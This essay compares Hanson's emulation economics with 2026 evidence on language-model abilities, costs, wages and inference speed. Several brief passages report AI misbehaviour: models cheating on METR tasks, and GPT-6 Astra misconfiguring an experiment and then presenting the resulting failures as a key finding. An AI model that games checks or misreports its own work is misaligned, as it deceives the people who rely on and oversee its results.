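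According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best horizon rose from about four minutes in early 2024 to about 17 hours by April 2026, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, since only five of its 228 took humans 16 hours or more. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements to include much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take humans about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

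These figures overstate the models' abilities in two ways. Models fail half their attempts at tasks of the horizon length, and the horizon for 80% success is roughly four to ten times shorter (about three hours for the early Mythos). Models also cheat, and on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed.

The same November update also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and they did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

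Ordinary work at AI companies falls in between. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore roughly three hours, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

The gap is wider if the work has to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For 80% success, the METR-style estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from another index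 of AI ability, and staff may give the models some tasks that nobody could do.

Results are similar for tests of paid office work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses realistic tasks from many occupations, prepared with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on the benchmark by February, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. The institute suggested that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because those are quick to grade.

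The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. In early results, quoted in a reader's comment on Epoch AI's newsletter, the best agent automated only 2.5% of them and GPT-5 1.7%. Those scores are now out of date. By November 2026, Hinchcliffe (2026) described AI that completes entire remote-work projects unassisted in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Yet as recently as June, Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* that agents rarely met professional standards on a new benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

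Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models five kinds of task, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who can run an experiment would usually notice this sort of mistake, and so would an emulation of that person.

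### Physical work

Language models do worst at physical work, where they need robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, it will take 40 years for that share to reach 10%.

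This matches Hanson's continuum model, in which a machine that can do a job replaces the worker only if it is cheaper. It also qualifies his plateau. Hanson wrote that an emulation could do all physical work if it had "a well-engineered android body". An emulated nurse would know how to use robot hands, which today's robots mostly don't, but her employer would still have to buy them. Emulations would therefore have spread through office work much faster than through nursing or plumbing.

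### Whether the gaps close together

So far, replacement has been uneven across tasks. Newport's *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* notes that coding agents were already impressive before 2025, but that nothing comparable arrived for other kinds of work that year. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Hong and colleagues give a smaller example of this unevenness. They dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

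But a large gap in ability may mean only a short delay. In February, Epoch AI reported that time horizons for tasks on a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, though they were growing at about the same rate. If every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's main one now does, a task type with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a 1,000-fold gap is ten doublings, or three years. That is still less than the seven and a half years in the example of the emulated lawyer and clerk.

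This can happen because a new language model usually improves many abilities at once. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing GPT-6 Astra as the world's best model at using a computer, able to fill out online forms and update customer records. Some gaps also come from the tools around a model. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model got almost everything right on the same test, ARC-AGI-3, when it used a custom adapter instead of the standard setup. A better connection to the task can close such a gap in weeks, without new training.

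The calculation fails if judgment improves more slowly than coding. Much of developers' recent progress has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If horizons on judgment tasks double once a year while coding horizons double every 3.6 months, the ratio of coding to judgment horizons grows about fivefold every year.

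A job also includes tasks that nobody thinks to test. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If a model becomes better than the staff at writing questions in advance, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Epoch AI estimated a 50% chance that AI could do each of three chosen tasks by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, but expected the job itself to last some years longer. An emulation would take over the whole job, including the parts that nobody had listed.

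Language models' uneven ability is therefore good evidence that they will replace people in a different order than emulations would, with some professions losing work years before others. It is weaker evidence that the whole process will take longer, because the total time depends mostly on how fast robots and the models' judgment improve.

### The last tasks

Tasks that machines can't do may also limit total output, even if there are few of them. Suppose every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions, machines do 90% of the work at almost no cost, and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. Output can rise tenfold but no further, because people still have to do the last tenth. If machines do a share s of the work, the limit is 1/(1 − s), so raising s from 90% to 99% raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold.

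Hanson's model has no such ceiling. Its tasks are complements, but a lot of one can make up for a little of another. If machines do 1,000 times as much of their 90% and people do ten times as much of their 10%, output rises about 630-fold, ignoring capital. When Hanson reserved a fifth of labour's original weight in the economy for jobs that only humans can do, such as serving customers who want a real person, output doubled every 27 months. It doubled every 18 months with no such jobs, and every 16 years without machine intelligence.

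Some recent evidence comes from AI research, where computing power for experiments is the input that is hard to multiply. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting this limit, and that this rules out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. He still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, a doubling shows only that at most half the work is stuck at its old speed, so progress could still be capped at three or ten times its old speed.

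Across the whole economy, many tasks would remain for people while robots stay expensive. By Anthropic's figures, physical tasks take up at least a third of American working hours, so if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, perfectly automating everything else could at most triple output. This limit applies to both emulations and language-model agents. Either could raise it by designing cheaper robots, in which case a 40-year forecast based on past prices would be much too slow.

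## Copying, the cost of machine labour and wages

Once a machine can do a whole job, the wage for that job depends on how many copies of the machine people are willing to make. Hanson worked this out in 1994 using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he assumes that she is indifferent to having more lawyers like herself around, and that the copy would start without her money, job or spouse. She will probably agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, so there is some lowest income she would accept.

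The copy doesn't need savings, because an investor can lend it the price of its computer and take the repayments out of its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum plus those repayments, she keeps agreeing to copies, and each one adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse to be copied, a few who agree can supply the whole market, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. The wage falls to near the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of the person who will accept the least.

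Professional training protects a job only for a while. If lawyers' wages are high enough to repay the cost of learning law, copies of some other capable person will borrow the money and learn it. Hanson accepted that few people today who could become productive emulations would be willing to work for subsistence pay. But investors would look for those few, since they are the most likely to repay their loans, and within a few rounds of copying most emulations would descend from them.

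### A worked example

In an invented example, human contract lawyers earn $50 an hour and an emulated one costs $5 an hour to run, including loan repayments. Each copy then earns $45 an hour more than it costs, so investors pay for more copies, which pushes the wage down. Even at $20, a copy earns $15 more than it costs. Copying stops when the wage reaches $5, because another copy would not cover its costs.

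The number of copies this takes depends on how much more legal work customers buy when it gets cheaper. If p is the hourly price, k is a constant and ε measures how strongly demand responds, customers buy

Q = k / p^ε

hours of work, and all lawyers together earn p × Q. The table shows what happens when the price falls from $50 to $5.

| Response of demand | Number of workers | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
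| Weak (ε = 0.5) | about 3 times as many | about a third as much |
| In proportion (ε = 1) | 10 times as many | the same |
| With the square (ε = 2) | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |

In every row, a human lawyer's hourly pay falls by 90%. The last row shows how Hanson can expect both wages near subsistence and a rise in the share of the world's income that goes to wages. There are so many more workers that their total pay grows even though each earns very little.

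### Why wages might stop above the running cost

According to the summary of Hanson's book, almost all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand people have been scanned to make emulations that compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to emulated minds are available. In the invented example, the wage could then be from $5 to $20.

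One reason work may sell for more than its running cost is that a clan that is the best at some job may limit its own numbers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that clans might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover what they spent on training. Suppose a clan has no rivals, each hour of work costs it $5 to run, and demand varies inversely with the square of the price. If customers buy 1,000 hours at $50 an hour, the clan makes $45,000 above its running costs. At $10 it sells 25,000 hours and makes $125,000, and at $5 it sells 100,000 hours and makes nothing. Its most profitable price is $10, twice its running cost, so it stops copying once it can supply 25,000 hours.

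A second clan that is nearly as good can prevent this by charging $9. A thousand people and a thousand adjustments allow up to a million combinations, so several close rivals would presumably compete for most jobs. The forecast therefore depends on enough competitors as well as cheap copies.

### What a given level of ability costs

Language models aren't paid wages, so the nearest equivalent is the price customers pay for their work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model through a test by multiplying the tokens it used by their price. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

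Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test, and by a factor of 40 a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues think their own figure is lower partly because they counted every token. Newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens while working out an answer.

The fall from $50 to $5 reflects a drop in the running cost itself, whereas in Hanson's lawyer example the running cost stays the same and competition pushes the wage down to it. Gundlach and colleagues checked this with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so companies hosting them have little room to charge more than the computing costs. Prices of closed models fell only slightly faster than prices of open-weight models. Better algorithms contributed the most, cutting the cost about threefold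 a year, while cheaper chips and stronger competition each contributed less.

The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models got bigger and did more reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes AI lastingly expensive to use, since a developer pays the running cost again for every customer. In reply, an Epoch AI essay points out that the cost of any given level of ability soon falls. Both can be true for wages. Employers who need the best model pay a rising price, but workers whose jobs an older model can do face a competitor that gets several times cheaper every year.

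Prices per token show a slower decline. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they halve about every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These figures understate the change, because a cheap model in 2026 can do far more than a cheap model could in 2023.

The prices companies actually pay for tokens have also been falling. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. American firms paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. The drop came partly from price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and partly from customers switching to simpler models.

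An agent that writes 50 tokens a second in steps of 500 tokens, and rereads 50,000 tokens of files and notes before each step, would write 180,000 tokens and read 18 million in an hour. At 68 cents per million tokens, that would cost about $12. Almost all of the cost is for reading, so an agent that kept shorter notes could be several times cheaper. An emulated lawyer would remember the contents of a case file and would not have to reread it before each step.

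### How far prices are above running costs

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing. That is $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of computing, down from just over $2 the quarter before.

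Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, warns that the computing bill includes more than serving customers, so the ratio of 1.72 is not the markup on a customer's request. Anthropic also needs computers to train new models and run experiments. If, say, half the bill went to training and experiments, customers would be paying 3.4 times what it costs to serve them. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, estimated before the filing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, which would mean customers paid about 1.8 times the direct cost of the service.

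Both numbers are within Hanson's factor of four, though the comparison slightly favours his forecast. He measured wages against the cost of hardware in a competitive market, whereas the rent Anthropic pays includes whatever profit chip makers and cloud companies can make. The price customers pay may be a much larger multiple of the cost of making and powering the chips.

Some evidence suggests that developers' markups are under pressure. Anthropic charged nearly double OpenAI's average price all year, and by September its price was 90 cents per million tokens, compared with OpenAI's 48. Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that this suggested Anthropic had some power to set prices, but that the advantage was shrinking as OpenAI won customers with lower prices. Only 3.6% of the businesses in Ramp's data used open-source or Chinese models, so most of the pressure seems to come from a few large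 American rivals.

### How many copies the chips could run

In 1994 Hanson assumed for one calculation that a brain model running at human speed needs 10^15 instructions a second. One Nvidia H100 can do roughly that if low-precision arithmetic counts, so the 40 million H100 equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 40 million such minds. They could run 400 million if a copy needs only 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier calculation of how many copies a training cluster could run. Under the much higher 2026 estimate of what real emulations need, they could run about 2,000.

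For language models, counts of arithmetic are misleading because memory is usually the tighter limit. PitchBook explains that for each token a model writes, the chip must read the whole model out of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose that means reading 100 gigabytes, and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can do this 30 times a second. One agent using it alone gets 30 tokens a second, and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. If 50 agents share each reading, the chip writes 1,500 tokens a second for almost the same cost. But the chip must also hold each agent's conversation in memory, which limits how many can share. (Faster service means smaller groups, so it costs more.)

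Revenue gives another estimate of the number. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had paid for agents at $12 an hour, it would have bought about 1.4 billion hours, which is what roughly 2.8 million full-time employees work in a quarter at about 500 hours each. The real figure could be much lower, because customers also pay for chat and for more expensive models. It could also be higher in terms of work done, because agents are often faster than people. Either way, the number is small compared with the world's workforce.

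A shortage of chips and memory now limits copying. About half of Anthropic's computing bill, $5.0 billion, went on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, according to its filing. Part of that premium may pay for flexibility, but a company that could get enough computers on long contracts would have little reason to pay it. Anthropic plans to switch to cheaper capacity as new data centres open. PitchBook says high-bandwidth memory is scarce and everyone building data centres is competing for it.

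In the lawyer example, suppose there are only enough computers for 25 times as many lawyers, not the 100 times that customers would want at $5 an hour. Demand rises with the square of the factor by which the wage falls, so the wage settles at $10. Copies bid against each other for hardware until running one also costs $10 an hour, and the extra $5 goes to whoever owns the computers. A clan without rivals would choose the same wage, but would keep the extra $5 itself.

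### Who collects the gain

Hanson argued in 1994 that if most remaining humans owned shares in the companies that lent to emulations, and emulations put enough of their wages toward repaying the loans, most humans would get richer even though their own wages fell. Each emulation would be poor, but emulations would keep the income left after repayment.

A language model has no income or debts. Customers pay the developer, which passes much of the money on to its suppliers. Out of every $100 that Anthropic received in the third quarter of 2026, $58 went on computing and about $10 on staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. The gap between costs and revenue was larger at OpenAI. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 accounts reportedly showed revenue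 of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. These payments to Microsoft therefore exceeded OpenAI's total revenue.

These payments are partly an investment, since a developer that stopped training could run its existing models at a profit, though not for long. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Once rivals match a model, its price falls and customers keep most of what it saves them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has promised its suppliers billions while its customers can leave at any time.

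Suppliers carry some risk too, since Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease of its chips if Anthropic defaults. Prices may not stay tied to running costs. OpenAI's finance chief said in September that she would like businesses to pay for completed work instead of tokens. A contract that a lawyer would draft for $500 might then sell for $100 even if the tokens cost $2, at least until a competitor offered it for less.

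Developers' accounts don't include their customers' gains. A firm that pays $5 for work worth $50 to it gains $45, until its competitors do the same and it has to pass the saving on. National accounts would also treat emulations and language models differently. Emulations' pay would count as wages, so labour's share of income could rise, as Hanson expects. Payments for the same work by language models count as software sales and computer rental, so labour's share falls if people lose paid work.

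In both cases, people without wages depend on what they own or on transfers. With emulations, they would also depend on the copies respecting human property for a very long time. Caplan noted that emulations would live through thousands of years for each human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own, the chance of this happening within a hundred generations, or a single human year, would be about 40%.

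### Whether the copies would be docile

Caplan didn't expect that revolt, because he thought owners would copy people who would never attempt one. In his June 2016 review for Econlib, he described these "robot-like" people as humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. If owners chose them, he argued, emulations' lives would be roughly the opposite of most of what Hanson describes. In another Econlib post, he called talk of emulations' love lives and religion "silly" and predicted that emulations would differ only modestly from other general AI.

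In the same review, Caplan asked why owners wouldn't also motivate emulations with hunger, pain and death. Hanson writes in his book that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well in modern jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers hurt them. He later described on Econlib how copying would help a cruel owner, who could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and then punish any other copy that does worse.

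The prediction that workers will be threatened is separate from the prediction that they will be docile, because a worker who is content to serve needs no threats. Caplan connects the two in *Robin's Turing Test*, a post on his blog *Bet On It*, by arguing that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners save the expense of frightening them.

Hanson answered that he and Caplan both expected competition to favour the most productive workers, so the best evidence is what such workers are like today. The most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that he had used dozens of articles on productivity for the book and never found one that recommended robot-like workers or tortured slaves for modern jobs, and he asked Caplan for citations. Caplan's main example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb under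 threat of execution, but he accepted that slaves under Stalin and Hitler were usually unproductive.

Hanson also argued, in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, that slavery had been rare in history. He added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment for their copies or die against their will. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, wrote that some of Hanson's statements about slavery were wrong and others were open to dispute.

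Hanson and Caplan tried to settle how much this mattered by having Caplan check five random pages of the book. Caplan had guessed that at least 90% of the details were wrong, and put the figure at 80% after checking. Hanson recounted and got 63%, or 31% excluding disagreements that came only from Caplan's view of emulations as robot-like. The exercise is better evidence of how much of the book depends on human motives than of whether the book is right.

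Wages are among the things that depend least on whether workers are docile. If a hundred owners hold docile lawyers that cost $5 an hour to run, they will undercut one another until the price is near $5, just as emulations working for themselves would. Hanson similarly writes in his book that low wages take most of the profit out of owning slaves. Docility determines who collects any gap between the price and the running cost, and how the worker lives.

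Language models are closer to Caplan's worker than to Hanson's. They don't ask for pay or refuse to be copied, and a developer can test a model thoroughly before selling millions of hours of its time, much as Caplan's owner tests his copies. Developers produced this docility by training, without having to find a humble person to scan. But it is imperfect, since models have cheated on METR's tasks.

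### Wages and jobs so far

If Hanson's mechanism already applied to language models, pay would be falling in the jobs they do best. The clearest evidence so far is about hiring. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, April 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites a November 2025 study in which Stanford researchers found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since late 2022. They found no such change among older workers or in less exposed occupations.

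The researchers used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm would not count as an effect of AI. A relative fall compares the exposed jobs with the others, so if employment fell by 6% in the exposed jobs and grew by 12% in the others, the relative fall would be 16%. Pay had changed much less than employment.

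Other economists doubt that AI is the cause, since interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team found similar results when it left out technology firms, which answers part of this objection. Yale's Budget Lab used the government's household survey to compare how quickly Americans were changing occupations with the pace of change when computers and the internet spread. In 2025 it found no discernible disruption across the labour market as a whole.

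These two findings are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their employment removes about 0.3% of all jobs, which a survey of the whole economy would easily miss. It would still be an early sign of a larger decline if the same thing later happened to experienced workers.

Firms may be cutting jobs rather than wages because today's agents take over tasks but people still have to check the results. Tawil gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout machines and one employee who oversees them. Three people lose their jobs, but the one who stays is as necessary as before and may keep the same pay. Similarly, law firms, whose best lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, have strong reasons to automate drafting and hire fewer juniors, while the senior lawyers who approve the drafts remain scarce. An emulation of a senior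 lawyer could also approve the drafts, which would put senior lawyers' wages at risk too.

Hand-weaving is a closer precedent for Hanson's forecast. After mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in weaving fell sharply, and thousands of artisans lost their work. Machines did nearly the whole job, and demand for cloth did not grow fast enough to keep the weavers employed.

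Tawil sorts forecasters by how soon they expect AI to displace office workers and how many new jobs they expect. Amodei says AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The economist Anton Korinek thinks labour could become optional for the economy if developers build fully general AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, because models are brittle and firms are slow to reorganise. Investors such as Marc Andreessen expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. In support of this view, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940.

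For now, the firms that spend the most on AI buy it in addition to employing people. The top 1% of firms by AI spending in Ramp's data spend about $7,200 per employee per month, or $86,000 a year. That is more than many of their workers could earn elsewhere, yet the firms still employ them. These firms cut their AI spending by nearly 10% in August, which suggests that at the margin the agents were worth about what they cost.

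## Thinking speed in emulations and language models

The owner of an emulation could set its thinking speed by choosing its hardware. Hanson expected most owners to choose speeds far above human speed, and he worked out what this would mean for emulations' bodies, jobs and cities. Shulman thought speed could help one project get far ahead of its rivals. Language models already write much faster than people talk. But customers pay more per token for faster output, so running many agents is usually a cheaper way to get more done than running a few very fast ones.

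### How fast Hanson expected emulations to run

In 1994 Hanson imagined an emulation with a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall. He assumed that a human-speed mind needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build the microscopic mechanical computers described by Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology. Under these assumptions, a computer that fit inside the skull could run the emulation at about 260 times human speed.

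The body would move faster by the same factor. A person is about 260 times as tall as this emulation, and a leg 1/260 as long, moving at the same speed, finishes a step in 1/260 of the time. The emulation would use about 16 watts, and a person shrunk to its height would weigh about four milligrams. That much power in a body that small would make it "glow like Tinkerbell in air", so Hanson suggested that such emulations might live underwater to keep cool. Their neighbourhoods could have an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day.

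In *The Age of Em*, the typical emulation is a kilo-em, which runs at about 1,000 times human speed. A body to match that speed would be about a millimetre tall, but most emulations would work in virtual reality and seldom need one. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart. Managers and programmers would run fast, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks. If a manager runs at 8,000 times human speed and her staff at 1,000 times, she has eight hours to read and think for every hour they experience, so she can supervise more of them.

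Two pressures push the typical speed towards 1,000 times human speed. Emulations much slower than that would see their jobs change before their careers ended. Suppose a career lasts 40 years of the worker's own time and the economy doubles every month. A kilo-em finishes its career in about two weeks, but an emulation at 100 times human speed takes nearly five months. Output grows almost 30-fold in that time, and the worker would probably have to retrain. Emulations much faster than kilo-ems can't hold a normal conversation with someone across the city.

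### Why speed might cost nothing extra per thought

Hanson forecasts that the cost of running an emulation will rise in proportion to its speed, up to a factor of a million above or below human speed. This depends on brains being slow and highly parallel. A neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to respond to a signal, while a simple electronic circuit can do a calculation in about a billionth. In a simplified example, one processor could update a million neurons in turn and still keep up with a living brain. To run the emulation 1,000 times faster, each processor updates 1,000 neurons instead of a million, and 1,000 times as many processors are used. Each hour then costs 1,000 times as much but produces 1,000 times as much thinking, so the cost per unit of thinking stays the same. This works until each processor updates only one neuron, at a million times human speed.

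The example leaves out memory, which would be the main expense on today's chips. The 2026 essay estimated that a human-speed emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mostly because the chips have to store the state of every connection. Running it at half speed would save almost nothing, and doubling its speed might cost little until arithmetic became the limit. Hanson's rule therefore assumes hardware whose memory is much cheaper, relative to its arithmetic, than it is now. Nobody has come close to testing the rule, since the Fudan simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons ran 120 times slower than a brain.

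### The 15-kilometre limit

A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react to something. A kilo-em would take a thousandth of that, or 100 microseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in 100 microseconds, and in a conversation the signal has to go there and back. Two kilo-ems can therefore talk without noticing a delay only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. For any speed-up k, the limit is

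d = c × r / (2k)

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and r is the human reaction time.

The limit for people is 15,000 kilometres, which covers most of the planet. It is about 58 kilometres for the 7-millimetre emulation, 2 kilometres for a manager at 8,000 times human speed, and 15 metres for a mind at a million times human speed. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which cuts each distance by about a third.

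Hanson derives much of his picture of emulation cities from the idea that delays feel longer to faster minds. Most emulations crowd into a few very large cities, with faster ones generally nearer the centre. They meet in virtual reality, because a half-hour drive would feel like three weeks to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. They also buy goods made nearby and have little interest in space travel. Hanson noted in 1994 that signal delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast minds.

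### Faster growth or a faster race

Hanson lists the idea that fast emulations would greatly speed up growth among his "growth myths". If a thought takes the same amount of computing at any speed, a kilo-em (an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed) does the work of 1,000 human-speed emulations but needs as much hardware as all of them. An economy with a fixed stock of computers therefore gets no more thinking done by making its workers faster. His forecast that output will double every few weeks relies mainly on factories being able to make workers as quickly as they make other equipment.

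An economy that doubles every month would seem sluggish to a kilo-em, which experiences about 83 years in a calendar month. Doubling in 83 years means growing by about 0.8% a year. Hanson described a similar effect on saving in 1994. At 260 times human speed, an interest rate of 5% per calendar year is about 0.02% per year of experience, so a fast emulation has little reason to save unless the economy speeds up too.

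Shulman was thinking about a race between projects when he asked Hanson whether a million von Neumanns at 1,000 times human speed couldn't write a superhuman AI within a month. Each copy would have 83 years to think. A billion copies at human speed would work the same total hours, but each would have only a month. The difference matters because Shulman's equation counts all researcher-years as equal, even though some steps can't start until others finish. Faster copies avoid that problem, since a kilo-em does its thousand years of work in sequence.

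The two arguments apply to different kinds of work. If a factory takes three months to build, designers who finish the drawings in an hour still wait three months for it. Research on emulation software needs mostly thinking and computing, so a fast team could get far ahead while a slower one was still on its first design. But in his 2008 post, Shulman wrote that the limiting resource would be computing hardware, and the same hardware can run either a few fast researchers or many slow ones. His argument for speed is therefore strongest if research consists mainly of long chains of reasoning and needs few tests.

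### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. The chips run the whole network to choose a token, add it to the text, and run the network again to choose the next. Because no token can start until the one before it is finished, running a thousand copies of the model doesn't produce any one answer sooner.

As the wage calculations showed, a graphics chip has to fetch the whole model from memory for every token, and operators spread the cost of each fetch over many users. Faster output costs more because fewer users share each fetch.

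Suppose ten chips share a model that fills 100 gigabytes, and each chip fetches its 10 gigabytes at 3,000 gigabytes a second. The fetch takes 3.3 milliseconds, however many people are using the model. If each user then adds 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic, the time per token with n users is

t = 3.3 + 0.1n milliseconds

| Users sharing the chips | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per token |
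|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 7,500 | 1 |
| 10 | 230 | 2,300 | about 3 times as much |
| 1 | 290 | 290 | about 26 times as much |

Cutting the group from 100 users to 10 triples each user's speed and roughly triples the cost of a token. Giving all the chips to one user adds only another 25% to the speed, but each token costs eight times as much as it does with 10 users. Under Hanson's rule for emulations, the cost per thought would be the same in every row.

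An operator can move the limit by spreading the model over more chips, though the chips then spend more time exchanging results. Cerebras, an AI chip company, instead makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on it. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, explains that the model's numbers therefore never leave the chip. A model that fills 1,000 gigabytes would need 23 of these chips. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, describes a cloud service that combines both kinds of hardware and uses software to send each phase of the work to the chip that suits it best. The service's target is up to 3,000 tokens a second.

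### Speeds and delays in late 2026

Customers notice how long an answer takes to start as well as how fast it arrives. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, takes 214 seconds to begin its answer at the highest effort setting, according to *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. That figure includes the time the model spends writing out its reasoning. In another of the firm's measurements, GPT-6 Astra took 267 seconds at the highest setting and 3.3 seconds at the lowest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 takes 2.27 seconds at low effort.

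Once they start answering, the leading models write at similar speeds. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 71 tokens a second on one occasion and 39 on another, so any single figure is a rough guide. It measured Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69. Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Much faster services have appeared during 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a smaller coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. By August, Cerebras was running the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. In October, OpenAI got large gains from ordinary graphics chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Ultrafast version writes up to eight times as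 fast as the standard one, partly because OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on the chips. Eight times the two speeds measured for the standard version would be about 310 to 570 tokens a second.

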